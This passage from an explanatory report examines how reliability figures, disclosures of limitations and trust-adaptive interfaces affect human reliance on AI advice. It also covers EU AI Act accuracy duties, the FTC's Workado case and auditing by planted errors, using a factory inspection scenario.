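An introduction can give users more information than a warning because it can describe what makes the system fail. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave 418 British participants one of five introductions to an AI that assesses skin lesions. One group received only basic information. Three others also saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The fifth group saw both and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment.

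Participants then looked at the AI's assessments of 15 lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that influenced the AI. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's actual performance. They concluded that only disclosing limitations reliably affected calibration case by case.

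The support for this conclusion is uneven. The group that learned about the limitations differed significantly from the group given only basic information in three of six comparisons for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy. But it did not differ detectably from the group that saw both kinds of example, so the information about distorted photographs may have added little. A general trust questionnaire showed no effect after the researchers accounted for earlier differences between participants. Average trust in the predictions was 73 out of 100 with the disclosure and 67 with only basic information, so the disclosure did not lower trust.

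The particular lesions that people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust ratings matched performance, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since participants never learned which predictions were right. They also made no decisions about the lesions, so the experiment can't show whether disclosing limitations changes how much people depend on an AI.

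### Support that depends on trust

An interface could also respond to how much the user currently trusts the AI. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this with lay people answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. In each of 30 cases, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

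When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and the switch rate was 0.80 to 0.95, far above the 0.25 to 0.43 in the larger studies of individual users. But Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged the switch rate over all the decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between people and cases. The high correlation shows a consistent trend, but not that a trust rating can predict what one doctor will do next. The ratings may also have been close to a measure of how reliable participants believed the AI was, since they gave them just after learning whether it had been right.

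When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When people with low trust had first disagreed with the AI, this reduced rejection of correct advice by 13% to 31% and raised final accuracy by 10% to 19%, depending on the task. When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave reasons why it might be wrong. This reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing either kind of explanation all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

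Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before giving their final answer also reduced over-reliance. Showing people with low trust a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. Even if it had, it would be a poor way to earn their trust, because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

These results are promising but uncertain. Each group had only 20 or 30 people, and the main comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust. Since the support could change people's trust, the groups may have had different kinds of people at those levels. The approach also requires users to rate their trust after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from participants' behaviour instead, but their estimates were inaccurate.

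### Choices for the factory's screen

The evidence best supports telling the inspector where the AI tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three domains. The factory could replace "72.5% reliable" with "95% on the old design, 50% on the new one" and show the relevant figure beside each part. This requires enough tests of each design. If the 50% came from 100 test photographs, the AI's true accuracy on the new design could plausibly be between 40% and 60%. The inspector is right 70% of the time, so she should keep her own answer anywhere in that range.

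She will reject some good advice as a result. On the 25 hard parts where she and the AI disagree, the AI will be right about 7 or 8 times and she will be right the other 17 or 18. A manager who counted only the correct labels she rejected would conclude that the new screen had made her decisions worse.

Confidence scores are worth showing only if the factory has checked them on its own parts, because participants in the puzzle experiment readily followed misleading labels. If recommendations with high scores are wrong as often as those with low scores, it is better to leave the scores out.

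The interface can show a short reminder to verify beside each label. The reminder took Bo and colleagues' participants little extra time, but its benefit is too uncertain for it to replace more specific information. Showing evidence, such as a magnified view of the suspected crack, should help more than a written justification. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

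Pauses should be rare, because ten seconds on each of 1,000 parts would add nearly three hours of waiting. The factory could limit them to hard parts on which the inspector is about to give up her own answer, though Srinivasan and Thomason tested only pauses that depended on users' trust.

### What to log

Trust surveys are a poor guide to individual behaviour, so the factory should record what inspectors do. For each part, the log should contain the AI's label, the reliability information on screen at the time, the inspector's final verdict, the time taken, and whether she changed her verdict or opened the magnified view. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that behaviour such as consulting sources and revising answers may show more directly than satisfaction ratings whether people question and check advice.

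To measure the switch rate, the factory needs the inspector's own answer before she sees the AI's label. It should ask for that answer only on a random sample of parts, so that it doesn't slow her down or change how she uses the AI on the rest. A second inspector should check another random sample without seeing the AI's label or the first inspector's verdict. This sample has to include parts on which the first inspector and the AI agreed, or the factory won't discover the mistakes they share.

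The factory should then calculate the switch rate separately for easy and hard parts. An inspector who follows the AI on every easy part and no hard ones switches in 16 of her 41 disagreements, or 39%, and gets 82.5 parts right. Another who switches in 39% of disagreements on each kind of part has the same overall rate but gets only about 71 right.

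## What should rules require of reliability statements?

The factory can log how its own inspectors behave, but it usually has to take the accuracy figure from the manufacturer. A false or outdated figure misleads every inspector in every factory that uses the system, and always in the same direction. Suppose the manufacturer states 95% when the AI is right on only 60% of parts, and inspectors working alone are right on 70%. Suppose the false figure also leads them to follow the AI on 5 more parts in every 100, roughly the effect of higher stated figures in the speed-dating experiments. If their errors are independent of the AI's and they pick these 5 at random from their disagreements with it, they will lose about 3 correct verdicts and gain about 2 per 100 parts. Over a million parts, that is about 11,000 extra mistakes. A trust survey is unlikely to reveal them, since the dermatologists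 who trusted their AI more also accepted more of its bad advice.

### What providers in Europe must state

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, lenders and hospitals use. The company that develops such a system or puts it on the market is the *provider*, and whoever uses it is the *deployer*. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, providers must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that deployers can expect, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also describe performance for particular groups of people. They must list any performance changes that the provider had planned at the initial conformity assessment, which checks that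 the system meets the Act's requirements.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics. It requires a system to maintain an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, but sets no minimum percentage and prescribes no metric. The choice of metric can matter more than the number. If 10 of every 1,000 parts are defective, a program that labels every part "sound" is 99% accurate but finds no defects. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which may eventually narrow the choice. The Commission's *Recital 74* page urges providers to avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements", but a recital explains a law and creates no duty of its own.

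These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, and that the first group includes credit assessment and employment and the second includes medical devices.

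Many systems will not be covered even after those dates. The Act's high-risk duties apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly. Under the amendment's recitals, the provider may keep selling new units of the same model. A credit-scoring system launched in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale to private lenders in 2035 without any accuracy statement under Articles 13 and 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The factory's inspection system may never come under these rules, because the recitals exclude AI intended only for "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations" from the definition of a safety component.

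### Does the figure reach the person who decides?

Instructions for use are meant for deployers, which the European Commission defines as people, companies, public authorities and other bodies that use AI systems. In a hospital, the deployer will usually be the hospital itself, and the radiologist may never open the instructions. If so, the accuracy that the provider declares under the Act is not what Schrills and colleagues call instructed reliability, because nobody has told the radiologist, who makes the decision, what that accuracy is.

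Other articles make it more likely that she will hear something about the system's reliability. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables these people to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". A hospital could meet these duties with training that includes the figure or training that explains the limitations in words. Neither article expressly requires a percentage on the screen. The Omnibus has also softened a related duty, from ensuring that an organisation's staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy to supporting its development.

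Article 14 also covers *automation bias*, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The system must enable overseers "to remain aware" of this tendency, "as appropriate and proportionate". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call this an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight. The experiments give little reason to expect awareness alone to remove the bias. Peters and Scharlau gave people a sceptical instruction before the task, but it made no detectable difference to how often they accepted the AI's advice. The law firm DLA Piper notes that Article 14 also requires that overseers can disregard or override the output, but they may still not notice when a recommendation is wrong.

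### 98% claimed, 53% found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used general consumer law to act against a false accuracy claim. Workado claimed that its tool for classifying text as human-written or AI-generated was over 98% accurate for text from all kinds of generative AI programs (Federal Register, 2025). Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to the FTC, as quoted in the National Law Review.

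Someone who believed the 98% accuracy claim would have put the odds that a verdict was correct at 49 to 1, but at 53% accuracy they were about 1.1 to 1. An editor who could identify 70% of texts correctly by herself would have identified only 53% correctly if she had always followed the tool.

The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its tool as developed on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the model's training suited it only to academic text. The case therefore also concerns a system that people used on material it wasn't built for. A test on academic essays might have produced a much better figure, which could have described the test accurately and still misled someone who wanted to check a blog post.

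The final order dates from 28 August 2025, according to Mondaq. It allows Workado to make claims about the tool's effectiveness only if they are not misleading and the company has "competent and reliable evidence" for them at the time. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), the standard for such evidence is still developing and will probably involve information about a model's training and testing.

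The FTC's order restricts what Workado may claim, but a seller under such an order can comply by giving no accuracy figure, whereas the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give one. The FTC also acted only after customers had bought the tool, so its order protects future buyers better than past ones.

### A market in which buyers can't see the defects

In what economists call a *market for lemons*, sellers know which products are bad and buyers do not. Buyers will then pay only for average quality, which can drive good sellers away. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) simulated the buyers' side of such a market with 330 people on Prolific.

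Participants made 30 decisions about skin lesions, loan applications and hotel reviews, each with two possible answers. They could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems without first seeing its answer. They then learned whether the result was correct, and earned money if it was. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called "lemons", were right 15% of the time. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the researchers replaced all ten after every decision so that participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

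Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score for each system, supposedly from testing. All the good systems had high scores of about 90%, but so did a third of the lemons, while the remaining lemons scored about 65%. A low score therefore always identified a lemon, and a high one was less informative:

chance that a high-scoring system is good = good systems ÷ (good systems + high-scoring lemons)

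| Lemons among the ten systems | Chance that a high-scoring system is good | Extra correct results per ten decisions when scores were visible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Seeing the scores did not detectably change how often people delegated, but it helped them do better because they chose better systems. Participants in the speed-dating experiments had only one AI, so those experiments could not have shown this benefit. The finding suggests that accuracy figures may be more useful to an organisation choosing between systems than to an employee who has to work with the one it chose. Article 13 only partly helps organisations choose, since the instructions that accompany a system may arrive after the deployer has paid for it.

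Another 30 people chose among nine bad systems and one good one, but also saw the quality of each system's training data, so they could tell for certain which system was good. They got about 3 more decisions right in every ten than people who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 58% of their decisions, and by not delegating more they missed about 5 correct results out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust may explain this, but they did not test which one did.

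They also conclude that light disclosure rules may work better than detailed ones, noting that people with three lemons and only accuracy scores did about as well as people with nine lemons and full information. This comparison mixes the effect of disclosure with the effect of having fewer lemons. In the only direct comparison, between the groups that faced nine lemons, people with full disclosure got nearly 3 more correct results in ten.

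The lemons were also unusually bad, since they were right only 15% of the time on questions with two possible answers, much worse than a coin toss. With six lemons, picking at random among the high-scoring systems rather than among all of them raises the chance of a correct answer from 45% to 65%. If the lemons were right 53% of the time, like Workado's tool, the chance would rise only from 68% to 78%. The experiment had no real sellers either, so it can't show whether disclosure would drive bad systems off the market or teach their makers to get better scores.

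### The case against mandatory figures

The first objection is that an average can be correct and still mislead, as the 72.5% on the factory's screen did. That figure assumed equal numbers of old and new designs. In a factory where 80% of the parts are new, the same AI would be right only 59% of the time. Inspectors who judge 70% of parts correctly on their own would do worse by following it, even though the manufacturer reported its test results truthfully.

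A related worry is that benchmark results often don't predict performance in real use. The market experiment isn't evidence for this, because the researchers deliberately made its scores misleading. The Workado case is better evidence, but it involves only one product, and the FTC's account comes from a settlement.

A mandatory figure also gives AI companies a reason to improve the figure without improving the system. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices, but also research in which public report cards led health-care providers to select their patients. An AI company could likewise select which test results to report. If its system's true accuracy is 80% and it runs ten independent tests of 100 cases each, the best result will average about 86%.

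Finally, people may take a high reliability figure to mean they can stop checking. The speed-dating experiments don't test this, because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the model's. Checking less is sensible if the AI is very accurate and the inspector can't tell which labels are wrong anyway. It is most dangerous when her job is to catch the AI's few mistakes, or when the figure is wrong. Managers may stop checking too. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW institute, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

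These are good reasons to doubt the value of showing every user a single percentage, but weaker reasons to let providers disclose nothing. People who see no figure still make assumptions about reliability. In the lie-detection experiment by Bhattacharya and colleagues, participants who did not know how bad the worst adviser was ended up less accurate than they had been alone. Providers of such inaccurate systems also have the least reason to volunteer how reliable they are.

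### Better figures, and tests of behaviour

Several requirements would answer parts of these objections. Some already have a basis in the AI Act, while others rest only on experiments:

| Possible requirement | Position under the AI Act | What the experiments suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Tell deployers the accuracy | Required by Articles 13 and 15 | Scores help people avoid bad systems |
| Show it to the person who decides | Not expressly required | Higher figures raise dependence modestly |
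| Have outsiders audit it | Required for some systems only | No direct test |
| Give figures for the deployer's own cases | Partly required, through circumstances that affect accuracy | Knowing where an AI fails can improve reliance |
| Update it after changes | Instructions must be correct and list planned changes | Low figures keep their effect after the AI does well |
| Test overseers with planted errors | Not required by Article 14 | Trust scores and warnings are poor substitutes |

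An audit is most useful if the auditor chooses the test cases, because the company then can't report only the best of ten results. Even a perfect audit would only confirm the result for the cases tested. Under the amended Act, official assessment bodies can be involved in assessing biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products. The amendment does not list credit scoring among the categories for these bodies, so a lender would normally depend on the provider's own assessment.

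The deployer's cases may differ from those the manufacturer tested. A manufacturer can't reasonably be expected to test its system in every factory, but it could publish separate figures for old and new designs. Each factory could then weight those figures by its own mix of parts and check the result on a random sample.

The same kind of sample can reveal an outdated figure. Suppose the factory checks 100 labels and investigates if 72 or fewer are right. If the AI's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, the factory will investigate about 70% of the time. If nothing has changed, it will investigate about 3% of the time. The figure should also be updated when the AI improves, because in the speed-dating experiments a low figure kept its effect even after a perfect score. Each figure should therefore include a date and the version of the model it describes.

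None of this shows whether the inspector catches the AI's mistakes. DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides. This is useful, but a low override rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking it. To tell which, the factory could take 100 parts whose condition it already knows, label 50 correctly and 50 incorrectly, and mix them in with the regular parts. The factory would then count how many wrong labels the inspector overrules and how many right ones she accepts. It needs both numbers because an inspector who rejects every label would catch every planted error.

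It also needs to know how accurately she judges similar parts without the AI. If she judges 70% of them correctly alone but overrules only 40% of the AI's wrong labels, the AI's advice has lowered her accuracy on those parts by 30 percentage points. If she gets only 40% right alone as well, the AI has not made her worse, and she needs training or better photographs.

With only 50 planted errors, a result of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 54%, so the test is better suited to judging a team or a screen design than to disciplining one inspector. Planting errors also makes the AI look less accurate. If it is normally right on 95% of parts, adding these 100 to a batch of 1,000 lowers its apparent accuracy to about 91%, so the factory should spread them over a longer period. Inspectors who know about the tests may check more carefully. That helps if the tests continue all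 year, but it makes the results falsely reassuring if the tests take place only before a regulator's visit.

The factory can correct its planted errors before any part leaves the building. A bank would have to use fictitious loan applications, and a hospital would have to use old scans with known diagnoses, so that planted errors don't harm any applicant or patient.
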